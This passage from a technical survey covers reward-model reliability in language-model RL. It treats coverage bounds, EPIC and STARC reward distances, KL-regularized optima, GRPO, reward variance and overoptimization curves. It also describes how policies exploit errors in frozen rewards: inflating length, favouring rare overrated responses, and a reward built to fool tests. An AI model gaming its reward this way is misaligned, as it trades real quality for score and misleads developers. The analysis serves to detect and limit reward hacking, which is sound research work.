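The theorem also uses coverage, a measure of how often the reference policy produces the responses of some better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 times, then $C$ is 10,000. Huang and colleagues show that for any method of choosing responses, and any attainable coverage limit $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method's regret (its shortfall from $\pi^*$ in true quality) is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

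A small example shows why a better algorithm can't avoid the problem. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, every ordinary response has a true quality of 0.5, and one response in 10,000 is unusual. The learned reward gives every response 0.5, but the unusual one could be perfect (1) or worthless (0). In either case the reward's average squared error is 0.000025, so a test on ordinary samples would almost certainly find nothing wrong. An algorithm that avoids the unusual response loses 0.5 if that response is perfect, and one that chooses it loses 0.5 if it is worthless. Choosing it half the time loses 0.25 on average in both cases.

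The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a particular reward has such an error. Optimisation makes an error more likely to matter, however, because it moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those that score highly only because the reward overrates them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) document the same problem experimentally in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. They tested proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and chatbot training, all of which correlated with the true reward at first. When they optimised the proxies without restraint, the correlation broke down and the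 true reward fell below the base policy's.

A correlation measured in advance can still help decide how far to optimise, though it can't show that unlimited optimisation is safe. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

### Distances between reward functions

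Researchers in simulated control have tried to compare a learned reward directly with the true one before training any policy. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work well, because rewards with different values can rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over an episode these additions cancel except at the start and the end, so they don't change which policy is best.

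EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes both differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define it in three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form in which shaping has no effect, by subtracting averages over states and actions.
2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution.
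3. Report the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The regret from optimising the wrong reward has a proven upper bound proportional to the EPIC distance times a constant $K$. This constant is small only if the coverage distribution gives enough weight to the transitions that the optimised policies will make. EPIC therefore requires a trusted reward for comparison and a good guess about what the trained policy will do.

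Gleave and colleagues tested both requirements in a simulated maze, where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They compared five rewards with the true one, using transitions from a policy acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True score of new policy |
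|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool the test. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely reached that spot and the expert had no reason to, so Mirage looked nearly perfect on transitions from either policy alone. Mixing expert and random actions revealed the error, because the expert actions got the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it off course. Gleave and colleagues warn that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, has predictive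 power only for the transitions it visits.

The two adversarial rewards are more relevant to frozen discriminators. Each was learned by training a discriminator and a policy together, and those policies scored well, at −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very badly. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards were reasonable on the states that the original policies visited but not on those a new policy passes through. A discriminator fitted once against the starting policy is trained on early behaviour but not late behaviour, so its reward could be similarly unreliable on states the policy reaches later.

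In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC because its bound isn't relative to the range of scores that policies can achieve in the environment, so a small EPIC distance can go with a large loss relative to that range. Their own family of distances, also called STARC, takes the environment's dynamics into account. They prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

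Neither distance is easy to calculate outside small problems. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires access to every transition. EPIC can be estimated by sampling, but the estimate can be biased. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances for a simulated robot arm, they got 0.90 between a reward and an equivalent version of it, although the true distance was 0, and 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the equivalent version as closer than the opposite.

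For language models, the calculation is simpler if the discriminator gives one score to each finished response, because shaping can then only add a constant for each prompt. EPIC roughly reduces to subtracting each prompt's mean from both the discriminator's scores and a set of trusted quality ratings, then correlating the results. Trusted ratings are hard to get, however. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a true reward, developers could train several rewards by different methods and put more trust in a large group that agrees. This is risky for discriminators, because several trained on the same GPT-5.1 answers could agree because they all detect the same headings.

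### A sequence of tests

Developers need several tests because each one misses different errors. The stopping points below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not established pass marks. "Stop" means going back to the data or the features before training any policy.

| Test | Stop if |
|---|---|
| AUC on held-out prompts | It is indistinguishable from 0.5 |
| AUC with length and format matched | Most of the separation disappears |
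| Pairs from the same model, against a trusted judge | Agreement is indistinguishable from 50% |
| Best-of-N as N grows | Judged quality stays flat, or falls while the score rises |
| Bad responses written to score well | They often outscore the policy's ordinary good responses |
| Coefficients and top-scored samples | An easy change raises the score without improving the answer |

The AUC test is weak but has some use. PARED's AUC after SFT was barely above chance, so developers applying the test would have stopped before training on the reward. They would have been right to avoid the frozen reward with all eight features, because training on it reduced the win rate from 79.0% to 58.1%. However, the refitted version started from an equally uninformative discriminator and still improved on SFT, so an AUC near chance is mainly a reason not to freeze the reward.

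For the matched test, developers can pair each demonstration with a negative sample for the same prompt, of nearly the same length and layout, and recalculate AUC on only those pairs. If hardly any pairs qualify, length and layout separate the two sources almost completely, so the original AUC is weak evidence about quality. A moderate fall in AUC is not a reason to stop, because matching also hides real differences in quality.

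Comparing pairs of responses from the same model is the test closest to what GRPO will do. Developers show the judge two responses from the starting policy, in both orders, and count how often the reward scores the judge's choice higher. With 400 decided pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 54% is inconclusive. The judge should come from a different model family than the expert and any model that supplies features, as in Wiliński and colleagues' setup. Splitting the pairs by length also helps. If the reward agrees with the judge on 75% of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer but only 30% where it picks the shorter one, the reward mostly measures length, whatever the overall figure.

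Best-of-N optimises harder against the reward as N increases. Huang and colleagues tested it on school maths with a publicly available reward model. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward of the selected answers kept rising. With two of Sun and van der Schaar's three discriminators, the selected responses had already got worse by N = 10. Developers can plot quality against N with little extra computation by generating a few hundred responses per prompt once and drawing smaller groups from them. This test can't rule out rare errors, though. With N = 50, a response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times appears for only about one prompt in 200.

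Deliberately bad responses cover some of those rare cases. Each should keep the expert's style but contain a serious fault, as in a warm, well-organised answer to a child that includes one dangerous instruction. Padding a good answer to three times its length tests how the reward extrapolates. A language model can automate the search for high-scoring bad answers by repeatedly revising one to raise its score, with instructions to keep the fault. If the negative samples already include damaged demonstrations, this test needs kinds of damage that the discriminator hasn't trained on. Otherwise it only checks whether the discriminator has memorised its training examples.

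A small discriminator is quick to inspect, so inspection can come first. PARED's positive weights on length were visible before any policy training. Without the length feature, the frozen reward gave a win rate of 83.7% after SFT. Because features interact, developers should raise one at a time in typical responses and recalculate the score. A large network's weights aren't readable, so developers can instead score several thousand policy responses, mix the 50 highest-scoring with 50 picked at random, and ask a reader who doesn't know the scores to choose the better ones.

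## Optimising the policy against the frozen reward

A reward that passes these tests may still fail to improve a policy. The weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$, and the length of training mainly determine how far the policy moves. Whether that movement is useful depends on how well the score separates the policy's responses to the same prompt.

### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, training maximises

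$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible policy in four steps:

1. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, which gives $r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$.
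3. Solve for $\pi(y)$. The result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response.
4. Choose that factor so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rearranges the objective into $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. Training against a frozen reward therefore moves the policy towards one fixed target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers. The formula also applies when the reward comes from a discriminator.

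*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. This interpretation suits a discriminator well. If the negative samples come from the reference policy, the evidence at $\beta = 1$ is ideally $p_E/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which turns the prior into exactly the expert. In principle, then, one frozen reward is enough. This may seem surprising, because the frozen score compares the expert with a policy that training soon leaves behind. The KL penalty makes up the difference. For any response, the score minus the penalty is

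$$\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

which is the score that a perfect discriminator would give after refitting on the current policy. Sun and van der Schaar derive the logit reward from the refitted version, where the discriminator trains on the current policy's samples and there is no KL penalty. In the ideal case, both procedures minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_E)$.

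The result requires an exact log-density ratio, negative samples from the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. If only half of the negative samples come from the reference policy, as in the mixture recommended above, the target at $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $p_E \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/q$. The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$ can't exceed 2, and it approaches 0 for responses that the other sources produce much more often than the reference policy does. The trained policy then produces those responses even less often than the expert does, which is usually why developers included the other sources.

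If a discriminator uses only a few features and learns their exact expert-to-reference probability ratio for each prompt, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ matches the expert's distribution of those features. Among responses with the same features, it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities. A small model could therefore match GPT-5.1's typical length and helpfulness ratings without copying anything else about its responses.

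### How β changes the result

In the two-type example, the expert gives response A with probability 0.8 and the reference policy gives it with probability 0.2. The ideal scores of A and B are $\log 4$ and $-\log 4$. The formula multiplies the reference policy's 1-to-4 odds of A over B by $16^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the best policy gives A.

| β | Logit, initial model as reference | log D, initial model as reference | Logit, perfect SFT model as reference |
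|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the logit as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the expert. In Bayesian terms, setting $\beta = 0.5$ amounts to counting the evidence twice, which makes the policy far too confident in A, while setting $\beta = 2$ amounts to counting it at half weight. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy's probability of giving A approaches 1, although the expert gives B a fifth of the time.

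If the reward is $\log D$ instead, with $D$ equal to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the gap between the scores shrinks from $\log 16$ to $\log 4$, and at $\beta = 1$ the policy produces A only half the time. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ also gives A a probability of 0.50, because its target at $\beta = 1$ is the average of the expert's distribution and the reference policy's. With $\log D$, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.80, but only because the numbers in this example are symmetric. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, the probability would be 0.82. A monotonic transform of the reward can therefore change the policy that training produces, even though it leaves best-of-N selection unchanged.

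The last column of the table is for developers who run SFT first. Suppose SFT works perfectly, so that the fine-tuned model gives A 80% of the time, as the expert does, but the negative samples came from the initial model. The reward still scores A higher than B, so training at $\beta = 1$ raises A's share from 0.80 to 0.985. Sun and van der Schaar's Init-SFT reward relies on the same effect to go beyond the fine-tuned model, but here it makes the policy give A more often than the expert does.

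One way to prevent this overshoot is to draw new negative samples from the fine-tuned model. The ideal score is then zero for both types, and the policy stays where it is. Another is to keep the reward and start training from the fine-tuned model, but use the initial model as the reference policy. The optimum depends on the reference policy, not the starting point, so it is again the expert. Wiliński and colleagues avoid the mismatch by taking their initial negative samples from the reference policy, whether or not they ran SFT first.

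### What one wrong score can do

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain junk response once in a million times, and the discriminator mistakenly gives it a score of +8. Every other score is exact. At $\beta = 1$, the junk response has a weight of $10^{-6} \times e^8$, or about 0.003, compared with a total of 1 for A and B, so the best policy writes it about 0.3% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, its weight is $10^{-6} \times e^{16}$, or about 8.9, compared with 3.25 for A and B, so the best policy writes it 73% of the time.

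The change between these two values is abrupt. The junk response's share is only about 6% at $\beta = 0.7$ and less than one in ten thousand at $\beta = 2$. The KL penalty explains why. A policy that always wrote the junk response would have a KL divergence of $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, from the reference policy. The resulting penalty is 13.8 at $\beta = 1$, which exceeds the reward of 8, but 6.9 at $\beta = 0.5$, which is less than the reward.

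The discriminator and its accuracy on any ordinary test set are the same in both cases, so whether the reward is reliable depends on how hard the policy optimises it. A claim that a frozen reward is safe to use means little unless it specifies $\beta$ and the amount of training.

Practical values of $\beta$ are far below 1; Wiliński and colleagues used 0.01. At that value, a one-in-a-million response needs a score only 0.12 above A's to be as common as A in the best policy. The theory that makes the expert the exact target barely applies to such a run, because the run's true optimum consists almost entirely of the highest-scoring responses. The policy stays reasonable only if training ends long before it reaches that optimum.

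There is nevertheless a good reason for a small $\beta$. The best policy does at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, which implies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

If the reward is $\log D$, it can't rise above 0. Suppose its average on the reference policy's responses is −2. At $\beta = 1$, the policy can then move at most 2 nats from the reference over a whole response, which is hardly any change when the expert may easily be 20 nats away. Real discriminators often compress the log-density ratio like this, especially if they use only a few features. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the limit to 200 nats, which leaves the policy plenty of room to exploit errors in the reward.

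We also can't tell from the optimum how quickly training reaches it. A policy-gradient method can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. Wiliński and colleagues' runs had 1,250 steps of 64 responses, or 80,000 in total. If the probability of the junk response stayed at one in a million, the policy would have about an 8% chance of writing it at all during a run. Rare, isolated errors in the reward may therefore do no harm in a short run. Errors that vary by degree are more dangerous, because in almost every group some responses have slightly more of the rewarded fault than others. Excessive length is one such fault, and the policy exploited it in the frozen PARED run.

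### One step of GRPO

Most of the recent language-model studies optimise the score with GRPO, usually with four to eight responses per prompt. A response's advantage is its score normalised against the other responses to the same prompt. Each step raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage, while the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

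Suppose four responses have logits of −3.0, −2.0, −1.5 and −1.5. The mean is −2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. The step makes the last two responses more likely because their logits are above the group's mean, even though the discriminator gives each only an 18% chance of coming from GPT-5.1 rather than the policy.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that GRPO often makes several updates on the same batch, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated the responses. A clipping rule limits this drift. Once a good response's probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%, raising it further no longer increases the training objective for that batch. The rule limits each batch separately, so the policy can still change a lot over a thousand batches.

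PPO, an older method, trains a separate value model to estimate the expected reward, then subtracts that estimate from the reward the policy receives. *Stage Light is Sequence²* (2026), which trains a controller for stage lighting from expert examples, found that PPO became unstable when the value model couldn't keep up with a changing discriminator. GRPO was less sensitive because it has no value model. This advantage matters less for a frozen reward, whose scale doesn't drift. GRPO's remaining benefit is mostly that it is simpler, with one fewer network to train.

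Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, because the usual implementation doesn't divide the penalty by the same number. For a prompt whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective penalty coefficient on the original score scale is $\beta\sigma$. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is about 0.1, the effective coefficient is about 0.001. Training therefore optimises the policy hardest on the prompts where the discriminator's scores differ least.

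The result at $\beta = 1$ therefore doesn't hold for standard GRPO, even with a perfect discriminator. Multiplying every score by ten would change the optimum in the formula but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Developers who want the formula to apply can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO, a related method, does this using the mean score of the other responses.

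### One score per response or one per token

When the discriminator scores only the finished response, every token in a 500-token answer gets the same advantage. If a good answer to a child contains one careless sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too. Over many answers the error should average out if careless sentences appear more often in low-scoring answers than in high-scoring ones.

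A discriminator can instead score each token given the text before it. In the ideal case this leads to the same target, because the log-density ratio of a response is the sum of the ratios of its tokens:

$$\log\frac{p_E(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p_E(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Token scores could identify which sentence the policy should change, but they require the discriminator to score unfinished text, which often contains little evidence of quality. Small errors also add up. If the discriminator overrates each token of a padded phrase by 0.02, 400 such tokens gain a total of 8, as much as the junk response. In the earlier mathematics results, rewarding every token produced a much worse policy than giving one reward per solution. This suggests that the problem occurs in practice, although that discriminator was learning alongside the policy.

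One score per response seems the better default for a frozen reward. It is also easier to test, because a trusted judge can compare complete answers but would struggle to say how much a single token contributed.

### Why the spread of scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that low reward variance can make training very slow even when the reward ranks every pair of responses correctly. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on how long training takes to raise average quality by a fixed amount. The limit grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance under the starting policy, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit 10 times higher. The proof shows that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

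A second theorem compares two extreme rewards in a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter. One ranks all responses perfectly but gives almost equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce, so improvement can be arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one very good response much higher than the rest. Training on it quickly raises true quality, provided that the policy already produces that response sometimes. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore improve a policy much more slowly than a very inaccurate one, though this isn't an argument for inaccurate rewards.

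The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated the scores from a strong existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on preference labels, varying how many of the compared responses came from the policy itself. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the trained rewards, the true reward and the squeezed version.

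| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward, which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance, raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, optimising against one of the trained rewards raised true quality more than optimising against the true reward did. Across the rewards tested, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest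 correlation, at 0.94. These correlations rest on only a few rewards, and the squeezed one probably explains much of the negative figure for accuracy.

High variance doesn't guarantee an improvement in true quality either. In a second set of experiments, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. In the first set, when training on an imperfect reward continued long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The slow, accurate reward is therefore safer for a long run, while the less accurate reward with more variance may be better for a short one.

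These results apply to frozen discriminators, but the effect of squeezed scores depends on the RL algorithm. The experiments above used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would scale up the squeezed scores and largely remove their disadvantage, as long as the small differences between them were correct. If those differences are partly noise, GRPO scales up the noise as well. Suppose two responses deserve scores 0.01 apart, and the discriminator's score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The discriminator would put them in the right order only 56% of the time. If they deserved scores 0.2 apart, it would almost always order them correctly, but GRPO would produce advantages of the same size in both cases.

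A frozen discriminator gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors aren't random in the usual sense. They come from details such as an unusual word that happened to be more common in the demonstrations than in the model's samples. These errors may cancel out over many different responses, but an error that rewards something the policy can easily repeat will not.

Reward variance is also a reason to prefer $\log D$ or the logit to $-\log(1-D)$ when the policy starts far from the expert. Suppose two responses have $D = 0.001$ and $D = 0.01$. Their rewards differ by about 2.3 under the logit or $\log D$, but by only 0.009 under $-\log(1-D)$. With REINFORCE or RLOO, $-\log(1-D)$ would therefore give almost no gradient. The choice matters less with GRPO, because its normalisation removes most of this difference in scale.

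Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the best reward for one starting policy can be nearly useless for another, because the second policy may never write the responses that the reward distinguishes. Even if the reward is frozen, its variance can shrink during training because the policy changes. In the two-type example with the logit reward, the variance is 1.23 when the policy gives A either 20% or 80% of the time. It drops to 0.11 when the policy gives A 98.5% of the time, because nearly every response then has the same score.

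### Groups with almost identical scores

A discriminator is especially likely to have too little spread, since its training compares the expert with the policy and never compares two of the policy's own responses. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss can even favour identical scores. Take one expert answer with score $s$ and a group of $N$ policy responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$. The loss is

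$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{\,r_i - s}\right).$$

Each term is a strictly convex function of $r_i$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. So if $s$ and the mean of the policy's scores stay fixed, the loss is lowest when all the policy's responses have the same score. For example, if the expert's answer scores 2 and two policy responses each score 0, the loss is 0.127. If the policy responses score 1 and −1 instead, the mean is still 0 but the loss is 0.181.

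This seems to contradict the earlier theorem, in which the best Bradley-Terry score is the log-density ratio and different responses should get different scores, but the two results hold different things fixed. In the theorem, the expert and the policy sometimes write the same responses, so raising the score of a good expert answer also raises it when the policy writes that answer. The argument from Jensen's inequality fixes the expert's score separately, as if the policy's responses had nothing in common with the expert's. Real text is between these cases. The policy will almost never repeat an expert answer word for word, so the spread in scores within a group has to come from features that the discriminator has learned to recognise across many prompts. Cui and colleagues accept that training doesn't have to end in identical scores, because the expert's score and the group's mean also change.

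A Qwen2.5-3B model learned from GPT-5's answers over 1,500 steps, with a group of eight responses to each prompt. A group counted as having very low spread if the standard deviation of its scores was below 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at that step. The share of such groups was 8.6% in the first 500 steps, 8.7% in the next 500 and 8.5% in the last 500, so the problem persisted throughout training.

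More sampling barely reduced the share of low-spread groups. In runs with Llama-3.2-1B, doubling the responses per prompt lowered it from 8.0% to 6.8%, while doubling the prompts per update instead lowered it only to 7.9%. If the discriminator can't distinguish the responses, extra responses mostly add nearly identical scores.

Their remedy, Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning (GRGC), changes both the training of the discriminator and the use of its scores:

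1. While the discriminator trains, sort the eight scores in each group. Add a small penalty for their squared distance from a template with the same mean. The template's values are evenly spaced quantiles of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For eight responses they run from 1.53 below the mean to 1.53 above it, with wider gaps towards the ends.
2. Before calculating the advantages, standardise the scores within the group and raise their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A response three times as far from the mean as another becomes about 5.2 times as far.

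The share of low-spread groups fell below 2% in the Qwen run, and each remaining group contained eight identical responses. The advantages were also more robust to noise. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise to the scores, the top response stayed on top in 91.3% of groups, compared with 79.5% without GRGC.

They then trained four small models. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's ratings on the main test set. The ratings use Ma and colleagues' scale, where 50 means equal to the reference answer. The plain adversarial method comes from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

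| Model | Before training | SFT | Plain adversarial method | With GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.79 | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.93 | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.46 | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.50 | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

GRGC beats the plain method by 1.3 to 2.6 points, which is similar to or larger than the plain method's gains over SFT. GRGC also does better in tests without a language-model judge. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 46.4% before training, 39.8% after SFT, 44.0% after the plain method and 49.6% with GRGC. Cui and colleagues repeated the judging five times on the same answers, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that another training run would give the same result.

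It is less clear that fixing low-spread groups caused the improvement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the template alone lowered the score from 48.44 to 47.52 after one round of adversarial training but raised it from 48.52 to 49.60 after two. The power transform alone added about 0.4 points in both cases. Only the combination gave a large gain within one round. More than 90% of groups already had adequate spread, so much of the benefit probably comes from changing the relative sizes of the advantages in those groups.

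The template also provides no information about which response is better. The penalty depends only on the sorted values, so it is the same whichever response gets which value. Even if all eight answers to a question are equally good, the penalty encourages the discriminator to score them differently. The penalty's small weight, 0.01 in the main experiments, presumably limits the harm.

Cui and colleagues kept updating the discriminator throughout policy training, so they could correct the spread of its scores on the policy's latest responses. With a frozen reward, the template can only shape the scores of responses collected before training, so nothing would preserve the spread once the policy starts writing different ones. The power transform needs no updates, so it would work unchanged with a frozen reward. However, it gives extra weight to the highest scores in each group, where a frozen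 discriminator's mistakes are most likely.

Before optimising the policy, developers can at least measure the spread of scores by sampling eight responses to each of several hundred prompts and calculating the standard deviation within each group. They can then have a language model reword every response without changing its content, and score the new versions. If rewording typically moves a score by 0.3 and the standard deviation within a group is only 0.2, GRPO would mostly reinforce the choice of words.

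## How training against a frozen reward fails, and how the failure shows

A policy can raise its score under a frozen discriminator by becoming more like the expert or by exaggerating the features that the discriminator uses to recognise the expert. Early in training, increasing these features often makes the policy more like the expert. Once the policy has as much of a feature as the expert does, increasing it further makes the policy less like the expert, but the frozen score keeps rising.

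### How the policy overshoots the expert

Suppose the expert's answers average 600 tokens and the starting policy's average 500. Both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the answers differ in no other way. The ideal log-density ratio rises by 1 for every extra 100 tokens. The table compares this frozen score with the score from a discriminator refitted on the policy's current answers, assuming that only the policy's mean length changes.

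| Policy's mean length | Frozen score per extra 100 tokens | Refitted score per extra 100 tokens | AUC of the frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1 | +1 | 0.76 |
| 600 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 700 | +1 | −1 | 0.24 |
| 800 | +1 | −2 | 0.08 |

At 600 tokens the policy matches the expert, so length no longer distinguishes their answers. A refitted discriminator would then stop rewarding length and penalise any further growth. The frozen score would still give a 1,500-token answer 9.5, although the expert almost never writes one. The discriminator's estimate is correct. The ratio is that high because the starting policy is even less likely than the expert to write such an answer.

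The KL penalty determines where length stops growing. With the logit as the reward, the best policy averages $500 + 100/\beta$ tokens, which is 600 at $\beta = 1$, 700 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1,500 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the average is 10,500 tokens, so in practice only the token limit or the end of training would stop the growth.

Real discriminators add errors of their own. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. In the example above, no training answer is close to 1,500 tokens long, so a real discriminator could score an answer of that length at 3 or 30 as easily as 9.5.

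Random errors alone don't explain why quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a learned score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher score then always raises expected quality, though more slowly than the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as fast. When quality falls while the score rises, there must be another cause, such as errors that grow in the region the policy is moving into.

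### The usual curve

Gao and colleagues also measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then froze the smaller models and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell.

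For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. At any other distance, the gain is the peak gain times $x(1 - \log x)$, where $x = d/d^*$. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $x$ is also roughly the number of steps relative to the peak.

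| Steps relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps therefore loses 15% of the possible improvement, while training for twice the ideal number loses 39%. At 2.7 times the ideal, the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

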